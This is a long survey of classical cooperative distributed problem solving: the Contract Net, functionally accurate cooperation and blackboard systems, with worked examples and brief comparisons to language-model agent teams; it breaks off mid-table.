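# Cooperative distributed problem solving and distributed constraint satisfaction, and what they offer the study of language-model teams

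## What cooperative distributed problem solving is

Cooperative distributed problem solving (CDPS) is a branch of artificial-intelligence research that began in the late 1970s. It studies how loosely connected programs can work together on a problem that none of them can solve alone. Researchers at first called each program a node, as in a computer network. They now usually call it an agent, meaning a problem solver that acts on its own local information and exchanges messages with others. In 1992 researchers formalized distributed constraint satisfaction, which gave part of the field an exact model and algorithms with proofs.

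*Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1989 survey of the field's first decade by Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, explains the term with examples. In one, the problem is to design a house. One agent knows about the strength of structural materials, another about the space that different rooms need, and others about plumbing or wiring. Each can do competent work on its own part, but none can design the whole house alone. In another example, several stations, far apart, monitor aircraft. The stations may all run identical software, but their sensors pick up different signals, so they have to combine their views to get an overall picture of the traffic.

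This is hard firstly because the parts have to fit together. A plumbing plan that is good by itself still fails if it runs a drainpipe through a load-bearing beam. Durfee and colleagues require the parts to be mutually consistent even when no agent holds the whole design, so there may be nobody who can check it for conflicts. The agents also can't tell one another everything, because sometimes the channel is too narrow and sometimes preparing information to send and absorbing it on arrival takes too much computation. So each agent needs enough reasoning ability to work out what to do next, whom to tell, and what to leave out.

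### Why divide the work at all

Durfee and colleagues give five reasons to build cooperating programs instead of one bigger program, even though coordination is difficult. First, processors had become cheap, and linking many of them was an economical way to get computing power. Second, many problems are already divided. Sensors and factory robots stand in different places, several medical-diagnosis programs may bring different specialisms to one hard case, and a production line spreads its work over time. Third, smaller modules are easier to build and debug, and each specialist program can stay internally consistent even where medical knowledge as a whole is not. Fourth, working models of cooperation let researchers test theories from sociology and management. Fifth, AI systems will have to cooperate with humans on even terms if humans are to accept them.

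Those last two are reasons to study cooperation, but they do little to show that any particular problem needs splitting. The main argument for splitting is that some problems come in pieces, and it is weaker than it looks. No single site can sense a large region, so the sensing has to happen in many places, but every sensor could in principle send its raw data to one centre for interpretation, as Durfee concedes in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* (1999). Durfee objects that this could take a tremendous amount of unnecessary communication, compared with agents that interpret their own data and pass on selected results. That objection depends on the resources each arrangement uses, so it may not hold when those change.

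The survey lists four general goals of cooperation:

1. finish tasks faster by working in parallel;
2. widen the range of achievable tasks by sharing information, expertise and physical devices;
3. make it likelier that a task gets done by having more than one agent do it, perhaps by different methods;
4. reduce the harm that tasks do to one another.

These goals conflict. Two agents that duplicate a task for reliability lose some of the speed gained from parallel work. Agents that form solutions independently produce a greater variety of them, but also more inconsistencies to resolve afterwards. Durfee and colleagues therefore look for an acceptable balance rather than maximizing any one goal, an approach they liken to "satisficing", March and Simon's term for how human organizations settle for good enough. They apply the same idea to coordination, because working out the ideal activity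 for every agent, even in a network of modest size, takes far more effort than the improvement justifies.

### The case against a central coordinator

Durfee and colleagues mostly leave out schemes that put one agent in charge of making the parts fit, on the ground that centralized control "is contrary to CDPS". They argue that computing a good plan for many agents at once is intractable for a single planner. All the traffic has to pass through that planner, so it becomes a bottleneck, and incoming information can swamp it. If it fails, the whole network fails. In the air-traffic case, they add that a controller that has to hear from and answer every aircraft will generally be slow.

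Durfee and colleagues say that CDPS concentrates on problems for which centralization is not a viable option, but this does not show that a single coordinator never works. All three reasons against centralization are much weaker when the coordinator has a small team, a fast channel and a backup.

CDPS also differs from ordinary distributed processing, in which a network of computers runs many unrelated tasks. Those tasks interact mainly because they share resources such as a printer or a database, and the operating system hides the sharing so that each task can run as if it had the machine to itself. In CDPS, the programs work on a single problem, and each one takes account of how the work is spread over the network when it chooses what to do and what to send.

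Durfee and colleagues warned in 1989 that all the implementations they discussed were prototypes and simulations, and that no CDPS network had yet been put to real-world use. Their findings that one method of cooperation beat another come from simulators.

### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

Victor Lesser, who co-wrote the survey, had earlier worked on a speech recognizer at Carnegie Mellon University, and many of the field's methods come from that system. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes it. Users asked spoken questions about a collection of computer-science abstracts, such as "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?" The program had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly.

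Speech is ambiguous at every level. If a speaker may have said "till" or "tell", and then "rings" or "brings", there are already four candidate phrases, and each further ambiguity multiplies the number. Hearsay-II handled this with about a dozen independent programs called knowledge sources, each specialized in one thing. They shared a data store, the blackboard, where each could post a partial interpretation (a hypothesis) or modify an existing one. The blackboard was divided into levels, from segments of sound through syllables and words up to phrases.

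A knowledge source consists of a condition and an action. When something on the blackboard meets the condition, the action becomes available. One source cuts the recorded sound into labelled segments. The new segments trigger a second source, which posts likely classes of syllable. These trigger a third, which looks the syllables up in a dictionary and typically posts about fifty of the 1,011 words for each syllable position. Further sources string words into sequences, parse the sequences into phrases, predict which words could come before or after a phrase, and check the predictions against the sound. Whenever a hypothesis appears or changes, a rating program scores how credible it is. The blackboard holds the state of the work, and the knowledge sources affect each other only through it, never by calling one another.

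Far more actions became available than any computer could carry out, so Hearsay-II had a scheduler. It estimated how much each waiting action would help recognize the whole utterance and ran the one with the highest priority.

Durfee and colleagues do not count Hearsay-II as CDPS, largely because of its scheduler and the narrowness of its knowledge sources. A program that turns syllables into words, for example, is useless without the others. They compare such a component to a subsystem of the brain, and a CDPS agent to a person on a team, who can do reasonable work alone and better work if the team coordinates. Researchers still used blackboards in CDPS, and several later systems put a complete blackboard program inside every agent.

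### Constraint satisfaction

The requirement that the parts fit together can be written mathematically as a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP). A CSP has variables, a list of possible values for each, and rules about which combinations of values are allowed. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the rules hold. The standard example is graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. A map can be treated as such a network, with regions as points and shared borders as links.

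Take a map of four regions, A, B, C and D, and three colours. A, B and C all border one another. D borders B and C, but not A. The rules are

A ≠ B, A ≠ C, B ≠ C, B ≠ D, C ≠ D.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to colour the map, and six of them satisfy the rules. A, B and C must all be different colours, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possibilities. D must differ from both B and C, so it has to be the same colour as A.

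The map can also be divided among agents, so that each agent colors one region and checks only its own borders. A picks red and D picks green, which breaks no rule because A and D don't share a border. B and C each border both A and D, so each has only blue left, but they also border each other. Only A or D can remove this conflict, by changing color. This is a small distributed constraint satisfaction problem. Asynchronous backtracking gives agents a systematic way to resolve such conflicts. It was the first algorithm to let all agents act at once without a central controller and still guarantee finding a solution if one exists.

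### Coordination is not communication

In the example, the agents could have exchanged any number of messages ("I am red", "I am still red") without getting nearer to a legal map. Malone and Crowston, in a 1994 survey that drew on economics and organization theory as well as computer science, define coordination as managing the dependencies among activities, and communication is one way to do that. Durfee and colleagues call it a mistake to take programs that solve problems well individually, add a way of sending messages, and expect good teamwork. The agents also have to reason about how a message will affect the recipient's work. In their house example, an expert program for room layout sends out a quick, rough version of the kitchen, which lets the wiring and plumbing programs predict where in the room to concentrate. The rough version is worth sending early because other work depends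 on it.

Agents can also coordinate without messages. The survey reviews game-theoretic models by Rosenschein and Genesereth in which agents that know all the choices and payoffs can sometimes make reasonable choices without communicating, given the right assumptions about one another's rationality.

Durfee's 1999 account also distinguishes wanting to work together from being able to. Research on distributed problem solving generally assumes that agents want to cooperate, because a designer has built them to do so or has set up rewards that favor cooperation, and studies their ability to do it. That leaves plenty to study, since even people who want to work together on a group project can struggle to do so.

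Cooperation is therefore a process that takes place between agents over time, and a final score measures only its outcome. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, credit this process view to classical research, including a 1993 chapter by Durfee, and apply it to language-model agents. They point out that a team can succeed because one member did everything, or fail although most of its cooperation went well. So they record, step by step, whether each joint task had enough participants in the right place at the same time, with the necessary tools and materials already in hand.

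One of their comparisons shows why the step-by-step record is useful. Three agents, each running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, collected resources and made tools in a game world under a time limit. When the agents discussed their plans in turn before acting, their average shortfall on prerequisites was 0.07, against 0.24 when they worked without messages. But they scored only 182, against 809 for the silent agents, because the discussion took up time and they completed 54 steps of the game instead of 100. Scores varied a great deal over the five runs of each arrangement, though hardly enough to explain the gap. The record shows that the agents who talked made fewer mistakes about prerequisites but ran out of time, whereas the scores alone would suggest that talking made them worse at the task.

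### Language-model teams

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to text. A language-model team consists of several agents, each driven by such a model, that work on one task and exchange messages or share files. Several leading AI companies already offer such teams for programming. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) identifies four properties that these teams share with networks of computers: each agent has only its own local context, the agents work at the same time, they coordinate by sending messages, and any of them can fail. CDPS researchers of the 1980s would have recognized all four. Wooldridge (2026) writes in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that language models have given "new life to our old dream" of a team of experts solving what no single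 expert could.

The resemblance has limits. In a classical system such as the Contract Net, where a manager announces a task and other agents bid for it, a formal protocol fixes the kinds of message and their order. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts this with language-model agents, which brainstorm, divide the work and merge their results in ordinary conversation. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that messages in natural language can be ambiguous, and that language models fail differently from computers in a network. A computer typically crashes or falls out of step, whereas a language model may return a fluent answer that is wrong.

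Whether a classical result applies to language-model teams depends partly on what it assumes about the agents. Many of the classical proofs assume agents that follow the protocol and read every message correctly, and their conclusions are guaranteed only when those assumptions hold. The classical findings about the overhead of communication and duplicated work may depend much less on how the agents work internally.

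## Dividing work by contract, 1977–1983

Reid Smith and Randall Davis described two ways agents can help one another, which they called task-sharing and result-sharing. In task-sharing, an agent splits its problem into pieces, hands them to other agents and gets answers back. In result-sharing, each agent already has a piece of the problem, and the agents exchange partial results so that each can correct or narrow down its own. One of the aircraft-monitoring stations might share a task by asking a distant station to watch a region that the first can't see, or two neighbouring stations might share results by comparing partial tracks of an aircraft that crosses from one region into the other.

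Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, thought result-sharing was useful when bad data gives agents conflicting views, or when part of the problem is ambiguous on its own even with perfect data, but they had not yet studied it much. Their own method, the Contract Net, is for sharing tasks. Smith introduced it in a conference paper, *The Contract Net* (1977), and described every message in detail in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980).

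Davis and Smith divide problem solving into four activities: breaking the problem up, distributing the pieces, solving them, and combining the solutions. The Contract Net deals with distribution. An agent with a task to hand out doesn't know which other agents are idle or suitable, and an idle agent doesn't know who has work. Smith calls this the connection problem. In the Contract Net, both sides search for each other at the same time. A central register would also solve the problem, but every agent would then depend on it.

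### From announcement to report

For each task, one agent acts as the manager, monitoring the work and using the result, and another acts as the contractor and does the work. An agent can manage one task while working as a contractor on another, and most agents do both.

Contracting starts when an agent breaks up a task that is too large for it, or meets one for which it lacks the knowledge or data. It sends out an announcement with four main parts:

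- the eligibility specification, a list of conditions that a bidder must meet;
- the task abstraction, a short description that lets an agent rank this task against others;
- the bid specification, which lists the information that a bid should contain;
- the expiration time, a deadline for bids.

Smith decided against replacing the description with a numerical priority, because a single number works only if all agents agree on what makes a task important.

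Agents collect announcements while they work on other things. Each one discards the tasks it is not eligible for and ranks the rest. An agent can bid only when it is idle, and it then either makes a binding bid on the task it ranks highest or waits for a better one. The bid contains only the information the bid specification requires, plus a request for anything the bidder lacks and could receive by message, such as a program.

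The manager ranks bids as they arrive and can award the contract before the deadline if it receives a satisfactory one. If no bid is good enough by the deadline, it can accept the best one anyway, or wait and announce the task again. It doesn't notify unsuccessful bidders, because Smith expected such notices to increase message traffic enormously, so an agent doesn't know which of its bids are still under consideration. It may win several contracts and then work through them in order of arrival, perhaps while other agents are idle.

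If no node bids, the manager can find out why by repeating the announcement and requiring an immediate answer. Smith provides three replies for this: busy, ineligible, and low ranking. If every node is busy, the manager waits, but if every node is ineligible, it has to relax its conditions because waiting won't help.

A contractor may split its own task and announce the pieces, which makes it the manager of those subcontracts. Its subcontractors can do the same, so a hierarchy grows as the work proceeds. Contractors send results to their managers in interim or final reports. A manager can terminate a contract, which ends all the subcontracts below it. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again.

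Smith adds two shortcuts. With focused addressing, the manager sends the announcement only to agents it has reason to think are suitable. With a directed award, it skips announcement and bidding and sends the task straight to one agent, which accepts, or refuses and gives a reason. When nearly every agent is busy, task announcements only clog the channel, so an idle agent instead announces that it is available, and managers with waiting tasks reply.

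### A network of sensors

Smith and Davis demonstrated the protocol on a simulated network of sensors and processors, spread over a large area, that mapped the vehicles moving through it. One node, the monitor, assembles the final map. It knows the names of the agents that could manage an area but not where they are, so it announces the task to them by name and asks only for their positions. It uses the replies to divide the region into areas of roughly equal size and awards one to each agent it selects. The bids therefore help define the tasks as well as determine who does them, and the same procedure works with more agents or with agents in different places.

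Each area contractor then looks for agents to assemble related signals into groups, and each of those looks for sensors. For this last step, Davis and Smith give the actual messages. Node 25 broadcasts an announcement for contract 22-3-1:

| Part of the announcement | Content |
|---|---|
| Task abstraction | signal task; manager at latitude 47° N, longitude 17° E |
| Eligibility specification | must have a sensor; must be in area A |
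| Bid specification | position; name and type of every sensor |
| Expiration time | 17:30 on 28 February 1979 |

Node 42 submits a bid listing its position and its three sensors: S1 and S2, of type S, and T1, of type T. Node 25 awards it the contract and tells it to use S1 and S2.

Managers and sensor nodes choose each other by different criteria. A sensor node prefers the nearest manager, because communication is more reliable over short distances, and it waits until just before that manager's deadline to bid in case a nearer one turns up. A manager picks a set of sensor nodes that covers its area with a good variety of sensors. Neither side needs to know the other's criterion. An earlier network from the 1970s, the Distributed Computing System, used a much narrower bidding scheme, in which a request contained only the name of a program and the memory it needed, and a bid was the amount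 of spare memory.

Davis and Smith admit that they chose their assumptions carefully, including some atypical ones, to show many features in one short example. The example shows that the protocol can organize such a network, but they didn't compare the protocol with other ways of doing so.

### Counting the messages

A small example shows how many messages contracting takes. Suppose one manager has three tasks, T1, T2 and T3, and four other agents, W, X, Y and Z, are idle. A bid is the number of minutes an agent expects a task to take, and a dash means the agent is not eligible.

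| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 10 | 14 | – | 20 |
| T2 | – | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| T3 | – | – | 8 | 11 |

If every eligible agent bids, the manager receives eight bids and awards T1 to W, T2 to X and T3 to Y. Each of these agents later sends a final report.

The number of messages depends on the network. On a shared radio channel, one transmission reaches everybody, so the three announcements take three messages. If the agents are joined by separate links, each announcement must be sent four times. If the manager remembered from earlier bids which two agents were fastest at each task and announced the task only to them, it would get six bids and make the same awards. With directed awards, it wouldn't ask for bids.

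| | Announcements | Bids | Awards | Acceptances | Reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared channel, broadcast | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Shared channel, focused | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Separate links, broadcast | 12 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 26 |
| Separate links, focused | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Directed awards | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Focused addressing saves eight messages on separate links but only two on the shared channel, where announcements take the same number of messages either way. Smith also calls the saving there small. The main benefit is that agents not addressed can ignore the message after reading its first line.

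The shortcuts rely on the manager's memory, which can go out of date. If a faster agent joins the network, a manager that addresses only the agents it has favoured before will never get a bid from it. Durfee says that many implementations of the Contract Net leave the shortcuts out for this reason.

Seventeen messages are very few for three jobs of about ten minutes each, but far too many for three additions. Davis and Smith therefore recommend the protocol only for large subtasks where it matters who does them.

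### What the protocol leaves open

The Contract Net fixes the kinds of message and their parts, but the programmer has to supply nearly everything that goes into them. In CNET, the simulator that Smith built, each type of task has slots for eleven procedures, including one that ranks announcements, one that ranks bids and one that handles incoming reports. CNET has crude defaults for most of them. By default, an agent ranks the newest announcement highest. A manager prefers the bidder that asks for the least additional information, and simply adds the contents of each incoming report to its record of the contract.

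The protocol has no general method for valuing a bid, combining the results or breaking up a problem. Davis and Smith remark that a good decomposition is easy to recognize afterwards, but that few principles help anyone produce one. Eighteen years later, Durfee still thought researchers had given too little attention to the relation between how a problem is divided and who is available to do the parts.

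The protocol also does not guarantee the best match of tasks to agents. Davis and Smith give an example with two managers, A and B, and two bidders, X and Y. On a scale from 0 to 1, A rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while B rates X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2. Both managers choose X, and because bids are binding, X has to do both jobs in turn while Y does nothing. It would be better for A to take Y and leave X to B, since those ratings add up to 1.6, against 1.1 if A took X and B took Y. But A can find this out only if the managers compare ratings before every award, which Davis and Smith expected to cause too much delay and traffic. In the few experiments they had run, imperfect matching did little harm to overall performance. They used a simulator, so the finding may not hold where one agent is much better than the rest at a task.

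### When subtasks are not independent

Smith considered the protocol best for problems that break into a hierarchy of nearly independent subtasks. Durfee uses the Tower of Hanoi to show how well task-sharing can work on such problems. The puzzle is to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The smaller discs have to come off the largest before it can move and go back on top afterwards, which divides the puzzle in two. Since the position in between is known in advance, different agents can work on the two halves at once and divide them again in the same way.

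Durfee's formula shows how much decomposition can save. A puzzle of this kind that needs 27 moves, with three choices at each, has 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, sequences to search. Nine separate problems of three moves each have only 27 sequences apiece. If combining three partial solutions takes as much work as solving one small problem, then nine problems at the bottom, three combinations above them and one at the top take a single agent 13 × 27 = 351 steps. Nine agents working in parallel need 3 × 27 = 81. Almost all of the saving comes from the decomposition, so one agent working alone would get it too. The formula assumes that the pieces are of equal size, that handing them out takes no time, and that solving one piece never forces a change in another.

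The Contract Net can handle some dependencies, provided the manager knows about them. If one subcontract has to finish before another starts, the manager can record this and hold back the second announcement until it has the first result.

Suppose, though, that a lorry drives along the border between areas A and B. The sensors' coverage overlaps, so nodes on both sides pick up the engine noise and report a new group of signals to their own area contractors. Each area contractor asks its vehicle-tracking agents whether the signals come from a vehicle they are already tracking. They don't, so each area contractor announces a contract for a new vehicle. Two different agents win these contracts, and each announces one contract to classify the vehicle and another to locate it, which makes six contracts for work that three could cover.

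Every agent has followed the protocol and every message has arrived. But the two vehicle contracts have different numbers and different managers, and no step checks whether two announcements describe the same job unless a programmer has added one. If a single agent won both contracts, it would queue them as separate work. The final map might show two lorries, or a lorry and a bus if the classifications disagree, and the monitor would have only the two area maps to sort this out.

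Duplicated work can be useful when agents do it on purpose and compare the answers, but here no agent knows that there is anything to compare. In a footnote, Davis and Smith suggest that an agent near a border could send its signal groups to the area contractors on both sides. That would give both managers the same data, but it wouldn't settle which of them should track the lorry. Davis and Smith also concede that they do not fully understand how to get coherent behaviour from agents that each see only part of the problem.

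Durfee concludes that contracting can set up a sensor network but is not enough to run one. The vehicles' movements determine which areas' tasks affect each other, and the agents can discover this only by exchanging tentative results. A better auction wouldn't help, because the problem arises after each task has gone to a suitable agent. Later researchers tried to adapt contracting to interacting tasks, for example through the multistage negotiation that Conry and colleagues published in 1991.

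### Putting a price on a bid

The question of how much to bid got a formal answer from Sandholm (1993), in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*. Marginal cost is the difference that one more task, or one fewer, makes to an agent's total cost. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, gives the idea as a pair of formulas. If c(T) is what it costs an agent to do the set of tasks T, and D is a set of tasks that might change hands, then

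cost of adding D = c(T together with D) − c(T)

saving from removing D = c(T) − c(T without D).

A transfer is worthwhile when the manager saves more than the contractor's added cost. Sandholm built this rule into TRACONET, a system in which the dispatch centres of different haulage companies trade deliveries. Each centre first plans routes for its own lorries. It then announces deliveries that might suit another centre, and will pay at most what it estimates it would save by giving them up. Another centre that can do the work for less bids its own added cost. The manager accepts the lowest bid after checking that the deal still saves money.

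Suppose a delivery costs centre A 100 to keep and would cost centre B 60 to add. Handing it over saves a total of 40. In Sandholm's experiment the price was halfway between the manager's maximum (A's 100) and the bid (B's 60), so here it would be 80 and each centre would gain 20. The centres don't need to see each other's routes. Each deal takes them from one workable plan to another, so they can stop trading at any time and still have a usable schedule.

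The formulas also show why trading tasks one at a time can fail. If a lorry has two deliveries in the same remote town, dropping one saves almost nothing because the lorry still has to go there, while dropping both saves the whole trip. A centre that announces them singly will get no bids, so TRACONET can bundle neighbouring deliveries and offer them as one item. When no two centres can profitably trade any single delivery, a trade of two may still be profitable. Sandholm notes that even ruling out profitable trades of pairs doesn't show that the plan is the best possible.

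Smith's rule that an agent may have several binding bids open at once causes further trouble when bids have prices, because the cost of a new delivery depends on which other bids succeed. If a centre has already bid on one delivery to a town, a second one there might cost 5 extra if the first bid wins and 100 if it loses. A bid of 100 is safe but may be too high to win, while a bid of 5 risks a loss of 95. TRACONET calculated each bid as if no other open bid would win. This is quick, but an agent may underbid, for example when another of its bids wins and fills the lorry.

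To reduce the uncertainty, Sandholm restored the notices to losing bidders that Smith had left out. The manager answers every agent that received the announcement. With three tasks and four bidders on separate links, this raises the number of messages from 26 to 35. The congestion, however, came from announcements, which arrived faster than some agents could process them. Each new bid had to be checked against all the bids still open, so bidding slowed as open bids piled up. To relieve the congestion, Sandholm had agents ignore announcements older than a set limit.

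The test used a week of real delivery and vehicle data from five dispatch centres in Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. Each centre's agent ran on its own workstation and completed 100 to 200 cycles of bidding, awarding and announcing in half an hour. Transport costs fell considerably. When agents could have several bids and announcements open at once, costs fell faster per cycle, but an agent occasionally had to honour a contract that lost it money. When agents could have only one bid and one announcement open at a time, every centre's costs fell steadily, but over more cycles.

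Sandholm measured these savings against the centres' own initial routes, which a quick approximate method had produced. The savings therefore show that trading improved on those routes, but not how close it came to what a single planner with all the data could have achieved. The scheme also depends on centres reporting their costs honestly. With the price set halfway between the two offers, a centre that overstated its cost would keep more of the gain, as long as the deal still went through. The scheme also needs a cost function. The centres can base one on kilometres and lorries, but a manager choosing a good mixture of sensors cares about what the bidders can contribute, which their marginal cost doesn't measure.

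The protocol spread beyond sensor networks. *Conceptual Introduction to AgenTalk*, which describes a language for programming such protocols, mentions a version that distributed tasks among office workstations on a local network, and researchers have more recently tried contracting among language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, issued a preliminary specification of a Contract Net protocol in August 2000, and its record of the specification lists two further versions from 2001. *FIPA Interaction Protocols* outlines an exchange close to Smith's, in which an agent broadcasts a call for proposals, other agents may submit proposals, and the first agent accepts or rejects them. Like TRACONET, the standard includes the explicit rejection that Smith had dropped to save messages.

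## Exchanging uncertain partial results, 1980–1987

Contracting failed for the lorry on the border because the agents on each side never compared their findings. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill built a method around that comparison, which they called functionally accurate cooperation (FA/C) in a 1981 paper. Agents send one another tentative results and use what they receive to correct their own work until the network settles on an acceptable answer. Some of the tentative results are wrong, but only the final answer has to be accurate enough to use.

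Designers at the time usually tried to make such exchanges unnecessary by dividing the problem so that each agent had all the data for its own part and could solve it exactly with little communication. But *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (Lesser, 1991) points out that many problems don't divide that way. In sensing, planning and resource allocation, the data, expertise and computing power that a subproblem needs are rarely all in one place. An agent that requires complete and current information then has to keep asking for it and wait while the others confirm that it is still correct.

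AI programs like Hearsay-II already had to work with noisy input, so they kept competing hypotheses and used later evidence to choose between them. Lesser and Corkill, in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Cooperative Distributed Processing* (1979), proposed handling the network's defects in the same way. A missing message or an out-of-date record makes an agent uncertain, much as a cough in a recording does, and the agent can resolve both kinds of uncertainty while solving the problem. It then needs fewer messages to keep its records accurate.

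Lesser sets out when exchanging uncertain partial results works. The subproblems have to be fairly large and depend on each other. They can depend on each other because two agents are working on the same thing with different data or methods, or on parts of something larger that have to match. An agent must be able to reach a tentative high-level result, such as a partial track, from incomplete data. That result must also limit what another agent's answer can be, since otherwise it can't correct the other agent's errors.

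Each agent does more computation, but the network sends fewer messages because a track takes less room than the signals it is derived from. Agents also spend less time idle because they don't wait for confirmed results before continuing. They already correct errors constantly, so they can treat a broken sensor or a lost message as another source of error.

### Two sensors and a ghost

In Lesser's example, two agents, A and B, track aircraft by sound. Their regions overlap, and each agent receives data only from its own sensor. An aircraft flies from A's region into B's over ten time steps. Its sound also reflects off the surroundings and produces a ghost, a set of signals that appear to come from a place where there is no aircraft. A's sensor misses the aircraft completely at times 4 and 5.

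| Time | A's sensor picks up | B's sensor picks up |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | the aircraft | nothing |
| 4 | the reflection | nothing |
| 5–7 | the reflection | the aircraft |
| 8–10 | nothing | the aircraft |

Working alone, A joins its seven points into one long track because the real track seems to stop at time 3 and the reflection seems to continue it. A concludes that the whole track is a ghost, but it is unsure because it can't find an aircraft that would have caused the ghost, and the track may continue past the border, which would suggest a real aircraft. B identifies an aircraft at times 5 to 10 but is also unsure, because it has only six points.

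B then sends A its partial track. A finds that this track could continue its own first three points if A's sensor had missed the aircraft at times 4 and 5. So A splits its long track, joins points 1 to 3 to B's points 5 to 10, and fills the gap with an assumed position at time 4, when neither sensor picked up the aircraft.

That leaves A with the four points from times 4 to 7. The points from times 5 to 7 lie in the region that both sensors cover, and B has no matching signals there, which supports reading the four as a ghost. The completed aircraft track also gives A a source for the reflection, which it couldn't find before. The agents end up with a ten-point aircraft track and a four-point ghost. A's false seven-point track is gone, and B's track is longer and therefore more credible.

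B was the more confident agent, but adopting its map would not have produced this result, because that map started at time 5 and did not explain A's first three points. A's interpretation was mistaken but contained part of the answer. A had to use the part of B's result that bore on A's own data, then reconsider data that B's track didn't contain.

An agent that can do this is more complicated than one that works alone. It has to give the best answer it can with the data it has and revise that answer when more arrives. It has to keep alternatives and the information behind each one, because A could not have split its track if it had stored only the conclusion "ghost". When a message partly contradicts its own data, it has to be able to accept one constraint from the message without accepting the rest. Durfee and colleagues add that an agent shouldn't drop important local evidence merely because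 it conflicts with the network's preferred interpretation, which may be wrong.

### Three copies of Hearsay-II

Lesser and Lee Erman had tested the idea on speech in 1980. They took three complete copies of Hearsay-II, the speech recognizer with the shared blackboard, and gave each one a continuous stretch of the same spoken sentence. The copies could exchange high-level results such as possible phrases, but not the sound data.

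The stretches overlapped so that every word lay completely inside at least one of them. Lesser explains that this was necessary because of the program Hearsay-II used to check a predicted word against the sound. If part of the sound was missing, the grammar and the remaining sound together were too weak to narrow the choice to a few plausible words that included the right one. Without the overlap, the researchers would have had to rewrite the program to accept partial matches and change its scoring to distinguish a word that didn't fit the sound from one whose sound was partly missing.

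The three agents reached the same result as a single Hearsay-II system that processed the whole sentence, while exchanging only a limited amount of information. The three-agent system still worked well when the researchers made the communication channel unreliable and messages were lost. According to Lesser, dividing the work among three agents gave only a slight gain in speed.

The experiment used a real recognizer on a task it already did well, so the result is stronger than one from a toy problem. But the overlap removed much of the difficulty, because no agent ever had to recognize a word from half its sound. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could assemble phrases across gaps in their knowledge, but not whether they could interpret incomplete low-level data.

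The agents also wasted a great deal of effort sending results that were irrelevant or too late, and working out things that another agent had already found. Corkill and Lesser (1984), in *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, describe an agent that found a good interpretation of its own stretch early on. It had no way to switch to more useful work, so it went on producing worse alternatives.

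An agent with a noisy stretch of data had little to rule out bad interpretations, so it quickly arrived at a wrong one and sent it out. Agents with clean data then tried to extend the wrong phrase instead of pursuing their own correct results. Lesser calls this distraction. It happened because each agent treated incoming results exactly like its own, a rule that also made the system robust. No agent expected anything of the others, so a lost message disrupted no one's plans, but agents had no way to tell that a particular message deserved less attention.

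### Why sensible choices add up badly

Lesser attributes the waste to how agents choose their next task. Like Hearsay-II's scheduler, each agent runs the waiting action it rates highest, but the ratings depend on results that another agent may have.

Suppose two agents have these tasks waiting, with ratings out of 100. (The numbers are Lesser's, and the letters replace a more complicated notation.)

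| Agent 1 | Rating | Agent 2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | S | 95 |
| Q | 90 | T | 50 |
| R | 60 | U | 40 |

U contributes to the final answer and T does not, but agent 2 can't know this until it has the result of Q, which would raise U's rating to 60 and lower T's to 40. Each agent starts with its highest-rated task, so agent 1 does P and agent 2 does S. Agent 1 has not done Q when agent 2 finishes S, so agent 2 goes on to T. A single program with all six tasks on one list would have done Q before reaching T or U, and would then have chosen U.

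Each agent followed its own list correctly, but agent 1 should do Q before P. Agent 1 would lose very little, because the two ratings differ by only 5 and it will do both tasks anyway, and agent 2 would save the whole of T. To choose this order, agent 1 has to know that agent 2 is about to run out of good choices, and which of agent 1's results would help. Lesser counts uncertainty about these things as a new kind, which a program working alone never faces.

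Duplicated work has a similar cause. An agent can cancel a task when it hears that another agent has finished it, but by then it may have done most of the work itself. To avoid the overlap, it has to know what the other agent intends to do, and preparing, sending and using that information takes resources. Lesser therefore doesn't try to remove all duplication. If processors are idle, or if the first answer is so doubtful that the network will probably need a second one, letting two agents do the same task can be more efficient than preventing it.

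### The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed

Every new experiment with the speech system would have required major changes to it, so the Massachusetts group wrote a simulator, the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed. Its task came loosely from the sensor network that Smith had used for the Contract Net. Simulated vehicles move across a two-dimensional area, simulated acoustic sensors detect them with errors, and a network of agents has to identify, locate and track them. Corkill and Lesser described the testbed as fully operational in 1984.

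Each agent is a complete blackboard system in the style of Hearsay-II. Its knowledge sources turn signals into groups of related signals, groups into vehicles, and vehicles into patterns of vehicles travelling together. Because messages arrive in an unpredictable order, the researchers wrote each knowledge source to produce the best result it could from the information available, and to run again if new information affected an earlier decision.

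Experimenters can change nearly everything, including the accuracy, range and position of the sensors and the rules for which sounds indicate which vehicle. They can give an agent all the knowledge sources or only some, so that one agent works on signals while another only joins tracks together.

The researchers also added a planner, which Hearsay-II did not have. The planner considers the agent's assigned role, requests from other agents, and goals that arise from the agent's own data, and the experimenter decides how much weight each gets. The agent's role is stored in a separate data structure that the experimenter can change during a run. This structure holds the agent's interest areas, which specify how important it is for the agent to produce results at particular blackboard levels, in particular areas and times, and about particular types of vehicle. It also specifies which agents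 to send results or requests to, which to accept them from, and how important each exchange is.

A simplified calculation with only two kinds of reason shows the effect of the weights. Suppose an agent has a strong signal deep inside its own region and a weak one near the border, where its role is to help a neighbour.

| Task | Rating from own data | Importance for the role |
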